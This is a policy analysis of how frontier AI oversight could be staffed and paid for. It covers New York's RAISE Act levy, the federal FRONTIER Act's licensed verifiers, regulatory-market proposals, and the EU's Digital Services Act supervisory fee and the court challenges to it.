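The doctrine also works against one of the main attractions of self-regulation, its insulation from politics. Thomas argues that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so only a private board can be insulated. Yet the courts require that board to answer to an agency, which the president controls. Thomas would limit which rules the agency can edit, require it to give reasons and allow appeals to the courts. These limits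 would slow political interference, but if they went too far, a court could find that the agency no longer had enough control over the board.

### Proposed safeguards

Thomas's most important safeguards concern the board. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors together instead of each appointing one, and members would serve staggered terms of more than four years. A new independent governor would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independents. This requirement should produce governors whom companies respect, but it also lets the industry reject a candidate for being too strict.

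The supervisor would decide which companies must join the standards body, because incumbents could otherwise set the membership criteria to suit themselves. It would also approve the body's budget and could discipline the body for failing to enforce its rules.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* is more suspicious of industry money. Two of its three authors held senior AI posts in the government. The paper compares the plan to credit-rating agencies before 2008, which earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. It proposes separating the writing of safety standards from testing and from the shared tools that testers use. The industry would fund the shared tools but not the standards.

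This division is practical because writing standards costs much less than running tests on large models. It still needs a neutral source of funding, and Congress has so far provided little, as CAISI's small budget shows. It also leaves open who pays the evaluators, and so whether they have a reason to please the developer.

The proposal would also guarantee the body access to models, since it could otherwise examine only what developers choose to show it. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research shows how narrow voluntary access can be. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

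The council's paper disputes Frazier's account of the supporters' case on foreign trust. It predicts that allies in Europe and Asia would hesitate to accept the verdicts of an American body funded by American companies. It adds that a body with early access to every laboratory's models would be a prime target for spies, a risk FINRA has never had to manage on that scale. Security would therefore take a noticeable part of the budget.

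### Few payers, with or without a choice

A single national body with compulsory membership would remove the problem that Countrywide exposed, because a developer that disliked its examiners could not take its fees to a more lenient American regulator. The developer could still try to stay outside the legal definition, for instance by keeping a model just below the compute threshold, which is another reason to let the supervisor set the boundary.

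Under the White House accord, companies can again choose who oversees them, because each hires its own auditor. A developer that finds one auditor too strict can replace it, much as Countrywide replaced the OCC. Certification by SAFA might exclude the worst auditors, but the developer would still choose among the rest.

Concentrated funding is harder to avoid. A rough measure of a payer's influence over a regulator is its share of the budget multiplied by the chance that it will leave. The table applies this measure to two simple cases in which AI developers split the cost equally.

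| Body | Payers | Share of budget | Can a payer leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTS before 2008 | About 800 thrifts | Washington Mutual: 12–15% | Yes, by changing its charter |
| Compulsory AI body | Five developers | 20% each | Only by leaving the market or the legal definition |
| SAFA | Three founders | 33% each | Yes, if membership stays voluntary |

A founder of SAFA could thus withdraw more than twice the share that Washington Mutual paid. Under a compulsory levy, the regulator could recover a departing developer's 20 percent by raising the other four developers' shares to 25 percent each. This would protect the regulator's income but give the four good reason to complain together. Because there are so few members, a joint complaint to the White House might matter more than the fees.

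Thomas proposes charging the companies that supply computing power, who would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. If customers spent $200 billion a year on computing, a 0.1 percent levy would raise $200 million, enough to pay 100 engineers $1 million each and spend another $100 million on computing, security and other staff. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum rate to limit how far either the industry or its regulator could move the budget.

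This spreads the final cost widely, but a few companies would still make the payments. Google and Microsoft sell computing and develop models themselves, and Amazon sells computing and has invested heavily in Anthropic. Their leverage would depend on whether they could delay or dispute payment. A rate fixed by law, with penalties for late payment, would give them less room to bargain than an annual negotiation.

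## New York's RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act: registration fees and licensed verifiers

Under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, New York will begin charging the largest frontier developers for the cost of overseeing them on January 1, 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a national register similar to New York's and require the biggest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess how well a developer manages catastrophic risk. New York's charge can pay for all the state's work under its law, but the fee in the federal bill would pay only for running the register.

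### What New York requires

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced most of its text through a Senate bill introduced in January 2026 (New York State Senate, 2026). Section 1428 forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. A large frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year.

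The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. The statement doesn't describe the model, so the requirement is a registration, though it resembles a licence because developers can't operate without filing. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of the smallest covered developer's revenue.

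The RAISE Act created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the office within 72 hours. Every three months, large developers must also send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The act requires the office to review the incident reports but doesn't expressly require it to review the summaries. The office can write further rules, and from 2028 it must report to the governor and legislature every year. Only the attorney general can sue over missing safety documents, false statements or unreported incidents, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

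Large developers pay for this through a levy that covers the "direct and indirect costs" of administering the act. That wording is broad enough to cover investigators, rule-writers, computers and rent, but it might not cover a testing laboratory, because the act gives the office no express power to test models.

### Dividing the cost

The department must assess developers in "pro rata shares", but the statute has no formula, so a developer can't work out its bill from the law alone. The choice of formula could change a company's share by a factor of several. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and four developers, A to D, must pay for it. A is part of a large conglomerate and D is a small company.

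| Developer | Group revenue | Share of use in New York | Equal split | Split by revenue | Split by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400bn | 30% | $2.5m | $8.0m | $3.0m |
| B | $60bn | 45% | $2.5m | $1.2m | $4.5m |
| C | $35bn | 20% | $2.5m | $0.7m | $2.0m |
| D | $5bn | 5% | $2.5m | $0.1m | $0.5m |

An equal split is simple, but it takes a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. A developer just over the $500 million threshold would pay 0.5 percent of its revenue, while A would pay less than 0.001 percent.

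A split by revenue reverses this and makes the office depend on one payer for 80 percent of its budget. By comparison, Washington Mutual supplied at most 15 percent of its supervisor's income. Much of A's revenue may also be unrelated to AI. The department could count only AI revenue, but then it would have to decide how much of a search engine's or cloud service's income comes from a model.

Use in New York reflects the state's interest more closely, but it leaves out models that a developer runs only for its own staff, even though the act covers them. A developer also can't count the use of an open model on other people's computers. None of the three measures tracks the office's workload, which depends mostly on incidents and reports. Combining measures would make the extremes less severe. If the department divided half the cost equally and half by revenue, A would pay $5.25 million and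 D $1.3 million.

The act also has no maximum charge, whereas the EU limits its fee on large online platforms to a share of each company's profit.

### Setting up the office

The department announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026 and opened the registration portal on November 10, about seven weeks before the January 1 deadline. A small staff can probably handle registration, since only a few companies qualify. Incident reporting duties also begin on January 1, and those reports are harder to handle because someone has to understand what went wrong inside a frontier developer.

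The levy has the same weakness as the hourly fees at England's Building Safety Regulator. Developers don't have to pay until the act takes effect, so the department presumably used other money to recruit. But New York's slow start does less harm, because a developer that has filed and paid can keep operating whether or not anyone has read its reports.

The state is building some technical capacity elsewhere, in an AI evaluation centre at Binghamton. The centre has $55 million, more than five times the annual budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, though the gap is smaller if the money has to last several years. The RAISE Act doesn't mention the centre or give it a right to examine developers' models, so its access to them may depend on agreements like CAISI's.

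### What the federal fee would cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. Its registration clause closely follows New York's and would require almost the same list of owners and contacts. Registration would be annual, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for missing it.

The bill defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. This would cover a heavily funded laboratory with few customers, which New York's $500 million revenue test would not, but neither test would cover a developer with almost no sales.

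The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would assign most of the government's work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would require the Under Secretary to charge fees that cover the cost of administering "this subsection", which deals only with registration. No other clause provides money for the government's tasks.

| Work | Who pays under the bill |
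|---|---|
| Register of large developers | Large developers, through the fee |
| Rules on safety plans and verifiers | Not specified |
| Review of incident and internal-use reports | Not specified |
| Licensing and supervision of IVOs | Not specified |
| Emergency orders and hearings | Not specified |
| Annual compliance audit | The developer |
| IVO assessments | Presumably the developer |

Congress would therefore have to appropriate money for the unspecified items, which are likely to cost far more than the register. The FAA once estimated that extra staff would cost $180,000 each. At that rate, an office with two employees running the register and 50 doing everything else would cost about $9.4 million a year. The fee would bring in $360,000, or 4 percent of that. Under New York's wording, it could cover the full amount.

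The office might not get even that small fee, because the bill doesn't authorize it to spend what it collects. The SEC and the EPA collected fees they couldn't use for the same reason.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. If the developer demanded a hearing, the Secretary would have to hold and decide it within 30 days and show that adequate evidence supported the order. A department without its own specialists would struggle to do this against a developer that knows the model far better, and might hesitate to act.

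Congress could also supply experts through CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a separate Obernolte bill in June to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. An authorisation lets Congress appropriate money later but doesn't provide any.

### How verification would work

Two kinds of outside check appear in the bill. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own published safety plan. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need an IVO to judge whether the plan was good enough. A company could pass the audit by faithfully carrying out a weak plan, so the second check is the more demanding one. It would proceed as follows:

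1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary issues rules for licensing IVOs.
2. An applicant submits a plan that covers its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary can license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
3. Very large developers must hire an IVO within a year of the first licence that goes to a verifier with capacity to take on a client. A company that qualifies later may have 90 days.
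4. The developer gives the IVO access to unredacted records, systems and staff. It may impose reasonable security rules.
5. The IVO reports at least every six months, sending the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
6. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
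7. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Because the IVO reports to the developer and officials simultaneously, the developer can't persuade it to soften its findings before officials see them. OpenAI's embedded assessors have no such duty to report to a regulator.

The rules on payment are less complete. For the annual audit, the bill bars the developer from making payment depend on the result, and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The section on IVOs contains neither rule. It requires the developer to "retain" an IVO, which implies paying it, and leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. The Under Secretary will have to explain in those regulations how a firm can be independent of the AI industry when developers provide most of its income.

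IVOs would also have to apply an unusual standard, under which a developer has done enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $100 billion in benefits and sees a 1 percent chance that it will cause $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model passes on a simple calculation. Someone who cares more about avoiding the worst outcome would reject it. Two honest IVOs could also reach opposite conclusions because they estimate the benefits differently, and a developer could choose the more optimistic IVO.

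An IVO cannot stop a release. As introduced, the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations, although the regulations could make correction mandatory in some cases. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

### From too few officials to too few verifiers

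This design needs fewer government specialists than a licensing system in which officials examine every model. The Under Secretary would judge a few IVOs, which would do the continuing work. But the country would still need the experts, and the bottleneck would move to the private firms that employ them.

If five developers qualify as very large and each assessment keeps 12 specialists busy all year, the IVOs would need 60 specialists. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, each developer would pay $12 million a year. That is less than 0.4 percent of the average $3.3 billion a year that a developer at the spending threshold spends on AI, so developers can easily afford it. But if the IVOs have only 36 suitable people between them, they can assess only three of the five developers.

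The bill partly anticipates this by delaying developers' duty to hire an IVO until the government has licensed one with capacity, so developers aren't punished for a lack of verifiers. But the duty might never begin, because the bill sets no date by which the Under Secretary must license anyone. If the first licence came six months after the rules, developers would have until two years after enactment to hire an IVO, and the first report could take another six months. Developers could release several models in that time, given that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra less than two months apart.

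Once the period begins, it applies to every very large developer, even if the first IVO can take only one client. A developer that couldn't find a verifier within the year would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the bill provides no waiver. Developers would probably press the Under Secretary to license more firms quickly, including some with less expertise.

They would be recruiting from a pool of specialists who are already in demand. The White House accord, embedded evaluation and the FRONTIER Act's own annual audits all call for similar specialists. Independence rules would shrink the pool further. For example, Accenture might not qualify to assess Anthropic, its business partner.

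Subcontracting might help, because a large audit firm could hold the licence and pay a small laboratory to test for dangerous capabilities, while remaining responsible for the result. But two IVOs could rely on the same laboratory, so the number of licences could overstate the capacity for testing. The Government Accountability Office would have to report each year on whether IVOs can meet demand, and it would learn more by counting specialists than licences.

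A shortage would also make it harder to discipline verifiers. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. If one of three verifiers lost its licence, its clients would need a new verifier immediately, and the other two might not have room for them. England's building regulator had a similar problem when two private inspection firms stopped work. An official who foresees this disruption may leave a mediocre IVO in place.

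Revocation would be the main sanction, because the bill protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection should encourage firms to enter a market where one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them, but it also removes a reason to be careful.

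A shortage of IVOs would leave models in use without an adequate assessment, rather than delaying their release as the shortage of inspectors delayed tower blocks in England. The public would find this harder to notice than a delay.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the basic idea in a 2019 paper and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They thought governments lacked the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulating companies would not be accountable to the public. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government monitors the results and withdraws licences from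 regulators that fail.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies would certify developers, who would then be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The FRONTIER Act takes compulsory participation from the first proposal and the use of legal protection as an incentive from Ball's. However, it protects the verifier instead of the developer, who can still be sued even after a favourable report.

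Competition improves oversight only if the government can tell good verifiers from bad ones. It could compare accident rates for self-driving cars, but AI catastrophes should be too rare for that kind of comparison. Suppose a good verifier keeps the annual chance of a catastrophe at each developer to 1 in 1,000, and a careless one lets it rise to 1 in 100. If each oversaw five developers for ten years, the good verifier would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe, and the careless one would still have a 60 percent chance. By then, developers might have moved to the careless verifier because it charged less and asked for less.

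As a partial remedy, the bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. The Under Secretary could then compare the two reports. Comparing two supervisors of the same bank similarly exposed lenient examiners. This remedy again depends on having a second qualified team and officials who can tell which report is right.

### Audit measures in California and Illinois

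As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This was close to Ball's plan. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Enrolment would give the public a list of auditors and somewhere to complain, but the state wouldn't have to judge an auditor's methods, whereas the Under Secretary would have to judge an IVO's.

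Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's or New York's law. From 2028, it will require developers in Illinois to undergo annual independent audits of their compliance with the state's frontier AI safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). New York requires large developers only to explain how they use outside assessors. The Illinois requirement will increase demand for auditors whether or not Congress acts.

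Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the Illinois law. Rebecca Kern, a journalist at The Capitol Forum, said a federal bill modelled on the state laws would meet less resistance because the two companies had already helped shape the requirements. Their agreement makes these laws easier to pass, but is also a reason to check whether the duties are demanding enough.

### The case for review inside government

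Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued on November 17 that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, MeriTalk reported. His bill would send models to the National Security Agency before release.

The point about clearances is persuasive for some risks. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon or break into a military network may require information that the government won't share with a private firm. Officials can clear outside experts, as they do for defence contractors, but this takes time, and the FRONTIER Act makes no provision for it. Clearances matter less for judging whether a developer follows its safety plan or monitors its own agents properly.

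His point about capacity also applies to the government. The NSA would have to hire from the same small group of specialists, usually for less money, and finish within the bill's 60-day limit. An IVO works inside the company all year and may notice a problem long before a finished model reaches the agency. The NSA could handle classified tests and IVOs the rest, but Congress would have to fund the government's part of both systems.

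Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposes a much stronger licence. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every 10 years, and Congress would have to approve charters for companies worth at least $1 billion. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release.

### State levies and the bill's prospects

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act could end New York's levy. Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's transparency law, SB 53, as examples of the laws this clause targets. If New York could no longer enforce most of its act, its office would have few costs left to charge for, and a federal office without comparable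 funding would take over the work.

Trahan proposed a different arrangement on November 19. Her revision would preserve state laws that protect the public better than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also expand independent verification, create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The revision would meet Fathom's main request, but it would also give the government more work, so its source of funding would matter even more. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29.

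If state laws survive, developers may have to pay several regulators. If ten states set up $5 million offices modelled on New York's, developers would pay a total of $50 million a year, partly for different states to review the same incident reports. At a panel in early December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued for one harmonised national approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress could achieve consistency by matching the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Making fees consistent would require a federal levy broad enough to replace the state ones.

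The bill has little time left in this Congress. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI package ready for a floor vote in December.

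Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, will have to start again, and that Democrats will then control both chambers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits and would also let stricter state laws stand. New York's levy will therefore probably be in operation before Congress decides how to fund a federal regulator.

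## The EU's supervisory fee on large platforms as a model for AI

Since 2023, the European Union has charged the largest online platforms and search engines for their supervision under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on illegal content and other online harms. It shares the cost by a formula, which New York's statute lacks for its AI office. The European Commission estimates what its supervision will cost, divides the total among the services by number of users, and limits each company's fee to 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, and its profitable competitors cover its share. The same limit applied to AI would exempt any developer that loses money, however large its revenue.

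### How the Commission sets the fee

The Commission charges this levy on services that it has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There were 24 at the end of 2025. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), the yearly procedure has these steps:

1. By June 30, the Commission publishes its estimate of the next year's supervision costs.
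2. By August 31, companies send in their latest accounts. The Commission uses the data available on that date to count each service's average monthly users.
3. Each service receives a coefficient, which is 1 for 45 to 54.9 million users and rises by 0.2 for every further 10 million. The Commission reduces the charge for a service that was designated for only part of the year.
4. The Commission divides the estimated cost in proportion to the coefficients.
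5. If a company's total exceeds 0.05 percent of its group's worldwide profit in the previous year, the Commission cuts the fee to that limit. It divides the remainder among companies still below their limits, and repeats this until nothing remains.
6. Companies see a provisional figure by September 30 and have two weeks to comment. The Commission makes its decision by November 30, and they pay by December 31.

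The 0.05 percent is a ceiling, although press reports sometimes describe it as a rate. A company that doesn't send its accounts loses the ceiling for that year.

### Three platforms, one of them making a loss

Suppose supervision costs €30 million and there are three platforms. Their coefficients add up to 5, so each point costs €6 million.

| Platform | Users | Coefficient | Profit | Limit | First split | After C drops out | Final fee |
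|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100m | 2 | €60bn | €30m | €12m | €20m | €22m |
| B | 50m | 1 | €16bn | €8m | €6m | €10m | €8m |
| C | 100m | 2 | Loss | €0 | €12m | €0 | €0 |

C made a loss, so its limit is zero, and its €12 million is split between A and B in proportion to their coefficients. This would put B €2 million over its limit, so A pays that excess too. A therefore pays €22 million and C pays nothing, although they have the same number of users.

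Before the Commission adopted this rule, the technology trade group CCIA (2023) called it punitive to make companies bear costs that belong to others. It argued that the rule broke the DSA's principle that fees must be proportionate to users. But the DSA also requires the fees to cover the whole estimated cost and sets the profit limit. Once a company reaches its limit, the Commission can't meet all three requirements exactly, because either the other companies pay more than their proportionate share or taxpayers must cover the shortfall.

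### What the fee raises and who pays it

The European Commission had charged the fee three times by the end of 2025, each time for the following year's work. The figures come from its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024, 2025 and 2026).

| Year charged | Total fees | Year covered | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €45.2m | 2024 | €45.8m |
| 2024 | €58.2m | 2025 | €42.6m |
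| 2025 | €54.8m | 2026 | Not reported by March 2026 |

The Commission charges the fee in advance, so it has money before the work begins. Taxpayers paid €26.1 million to cover the start-up period, from November 2022 to the end of 2023. The enforcement team grew from 29 people to 69 between March and December 2023, before the fees had paid for anything. The Commission therefore avoided the start-up problem that England's Building Safety Regulator had.

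Fee revenue did not guarantee that the Commission would have the staff it planned for. In 2025 it spent 27 percent less than it had forecast, partly because new employees arrived later than planned. The €15.7 million surplus will reduce the amount it charges for 2027. The fee also does not change EU pay scales. In 2025 a permanent official cost the Commission an average of €237,657, including buildings and computers, which is roughly a quarter of what Thomas estimates a good AI engineer earns.

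The regulation requires the Commission to report what each company pays, but its reports give only the totals. Bloomberg's unofficial figures for 2023, which The Verge Today repeats, are €22.1 million for Alphabet, €11 million for Meta and €3.9 million for TikTok. Together these are 82 percent of the total. Alphabet owns five designated services, including Google Search and YouTube. Meta's fee is close to 0.05 percent of the $23.2 billion profit it reported for 2022, so the fee had probably reached its limit, leaving other companies to pay some of Meta's share.

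Amazon and X probably paid nothing that year. Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* adds Snapchat to the list and quotes a complaint that loss-making companies are exempt even if they create a lot of work for regulators. The Commission, for example, opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and two years later made it the first company fined under the DSA.

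### The challenges by Meta and TikTok

Meta and TikTok both sued over their 2023 fees. They argued that the charges were disproportionate and were based on flawed calculations, according to Digital Watch's *Meta and TikTok contest the EU’s compliance charges*. Much of the dispute concerned how the Commission counted users. Companies had counted their users in different ways, and some wanted their figures kept confidential. The Commission instead used data from the analytics firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached its method to each fee decision.

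In the General Court of the European Union's *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), TikTok wanted the Commission to use the figures that platforms reported themselves, and argued that the chosen method treated platforms unequally. It also challenged the use of group-wide profit, the transfer of unpaid shares of the fee to other companies, and the Commission's cost estimate.

On September 10, 2025, the court annulled both companies' fee decisions because the Commission had adopted the counting method in the wrong legal form. The method was essential to calculating every fee, so it belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that supplements a law. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can object. The Commission had bypassed these checks by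 attaching the method to individual fee decisions.

The court accepted that the Commission could use one method for every platform and did not have to prefer the companies' own figures. It did not rule on group profit or the transfer of unpaid shares. Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the judgments also left open whether the outside data was a fair way to count users.

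Meta and TikTok did not get their money back. The court found no error in the obligation to pay a fee and feared that immediate refunds would leave the Commission unable to supervise platforms, so it kept the annulled decisions in effect until the Commission corrects the problem. They can stay in effect for at most 12 months after the judgments become final, according to *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on both cases.

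The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, so that period did not start in September. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act* dates the Meta appeal to November 20, 2025, and the Commission appealed in TikTok's case the same day. The challenges were still pending in August 2026, when Brandstätter's *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (2026) reported that there was still no clear method for counting users. The lack of a clear method also affects smaller services that don't know whether they have reached 45 million users.

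In May 2025, the Commission promised to propose a change to the fee rule by the end of June, according to *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change* (Newman, 2025). To comply with the judgments, it could write a new delegated act or amend the one from 2023, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. Parliament and the Council could then object to the method. Garot, in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, argues that the Commission should use a single method for fees, for designating platforms and for the user figures that platforms publish.

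More companies have since sued, and by March 2026, 11 cases over three years of fees were pending, including challenges by Google, Amazon, Zalando and the adult site Stripchat. According to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026), the newer complaints again concern group-wide profit and user counts. The lawsuits have not interrupted the Commission's income. Every company paid its 2025 fee on time, and the only late payment for 2024 was Meta's, which arrived eight days after the deadline, with interest.

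### Who pays for supervision under the AI Act

The AI Act has no equivalent of the DSA fee. The EU's general budget pays for the AI Office to supervise general-purpose models, and a levy on their developers would require new legislation. The act does allow a charge for advice from its panel of independent experts, but member states would pay it. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed charging companies that apply to it for an assessment of certain high-risk AI systems. This user fee would not fund the supervision of frontier models.

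The Commission can't spend DSA fees on enforcing the AI Act, but the fees pay for some oversight of AI on large platforms. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened proceedings over X's use of the chatbot Grok, partly because of manipulated sexual images.

OpenAI could become subject to the DSA fee. In April 2026 the Commission was examining whether ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine, according to PYMNTS (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Reuters, gives ChatGPT's search function an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. At that size its coefficient would be 2.4. But OpenAI would owe nothing in 2026, because the fee would depend on its 2025 profit and it lost billions of dollars that year. Google, which competes with OpenAI in search and AI models, would pay part of OpenAI's share.

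There has been a similar debate about charging a supervisory fee under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies. Supporters point to the DSA as a precedent. In July 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said a fee remained possible but there was no current proposal, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

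The Commission justifies the DSA fee as a way to secure enough staff, expertise and money. The same argument could support an AI levy, since the AI Office's budget now competes with other EU spending. The companies whose models create the work would also pay for it, if the fee formula covered them.

### Five ways to divide the cost among AI developers

Suppose supervising three AI developers, P, Q and R, costs €40 million a year. P belongs to a profitable technology group, Q is a stand-alone laboratory with large revenue and larger costs, and R mostly publishes open models. The table shows what each would pay if the regulator used only one measure to divide the fee.

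| Measure | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 200m: €20m | 160m: €16m | 40m: €4m |
| Group revenue | €360bn: €36m | €36bn: €3.6m | €4bn: €0.4m |
| Group profit | €90bn: €40m | Loss: €0 | Loss: €0 |
| Training compute in the year (operations) | 4 × 10^26: €16m | 5 × 10^26: €20m | 1 × 10^26: €4m |
| Models on the market | 3: €12m | 2: €8m | 5: €20m |

The DSA's rule would first split the €40 million according to users. But Q and R make losses, so they would owe nothing and P would pay the full amount, which is below its limit of €45 million. If P's profit fell to €60 billion, its limit would fall to €30 million and nobody would owe the remaining €10 million. The regulation has no provision for such a shortfall. One is unlikely while Alphabet and Meta remain so profitable, but a levy that covered only stand-alone AI laboratories might raise nothing.

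Although accountants check profit, a developer can lower it by spending more. Suppose developer Q earns €36 billion, spends €8 billion on training and has €25 billion in other costs. Its profit is €3 billion, so its fee is capped at 0.05% of that, or €1.5 million. If Q doubles its training budget, it makes a €5 billion loss and pays no fee, even though the regulator has more to supervise.

A fee based on users would miss internal use, as it would in New York, and would favour developers that sell mainly to businesses. It would also be difficult to calculate when another company builds a model into its own software, because the developer may not know how many people use that software. Counting visitors to websites and apps is easier, yet the Commission still ended up in court over it. A legislature that chose this measure could avoid part of that dispute by putting the counting method in the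 statute.

A fee based on training compute would be closer to what many AI laws regulate, and would favour developers that train efficiently. The figures would come from the developers' own records, and the law would have to specify whether to count compute used for failed runs, artificial training data and later fine-tuning. A developer that used little compute to train a model on a stronger model's answers would pay little, even if its model was nearly as capable.

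Models are easy to count, except that somebody has to decide whether an updated model is a new one. The number of models matches the work of reviewing each release fairly well, but charging by it favours companies with few models. R would pay half the cost despite having 1 percent of the three groups' combined revenue, and could reduce its bill by offering one model with several settings instead of separate models.

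Revenue is easier to verify than users or compute, and a fee based on it would also cover developers that lose money. But basing fees on revenue alone would make the regulator depend on P, as in the New York example, so revenue would work better as the basis for the ceiling. If the regulator divided the cost in proportion to users but capped each fee at 0.05 percent of revenue, R's share would fall from €4 million to €2 million. P would pay €21.1 million and Q, despite its loss, would pay €16.9 million.

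## Where frontier AI resembles these cases and where it differs

Of the nine schemes in this table, only those for drugs, reactors, airliners and high-rise buildings require a regulator to approve each product or project in advance.

| Case | Who pays | Fee basis | Deadline | Typical time to decision | Main cause of delay | Main failure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review of frontier models, 2026 | Taxpayers | None | 30 days' access, with no decision due | 13 and 18 days in the two June cases | No published criteria | No power to require fixes |
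| Drugs (FDA) | Companies, 78%; taxpayers, the rest | Application and annual fees | 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | About 12 or 8 months from submission | Too few reviewers before 1992 | More safety problems after approvals near the deadline (disputed) |
| Reactors (NRC) | Companies, 84%; taxpayers, the rest | Hourly and annual fees | 18 months, under a 2025 order | 22 months for the Kemmerer permit | Unfamiliar designs, incomplete applications | None shown; critics fear rushed reviews |
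| Airliners (FAA) | Taxpayers; manufacturers pay their own delegates | None | None | Five years for the 737 MAX | Closer scrutiny and design defects since 2019 | Missed the danger of MCAS |
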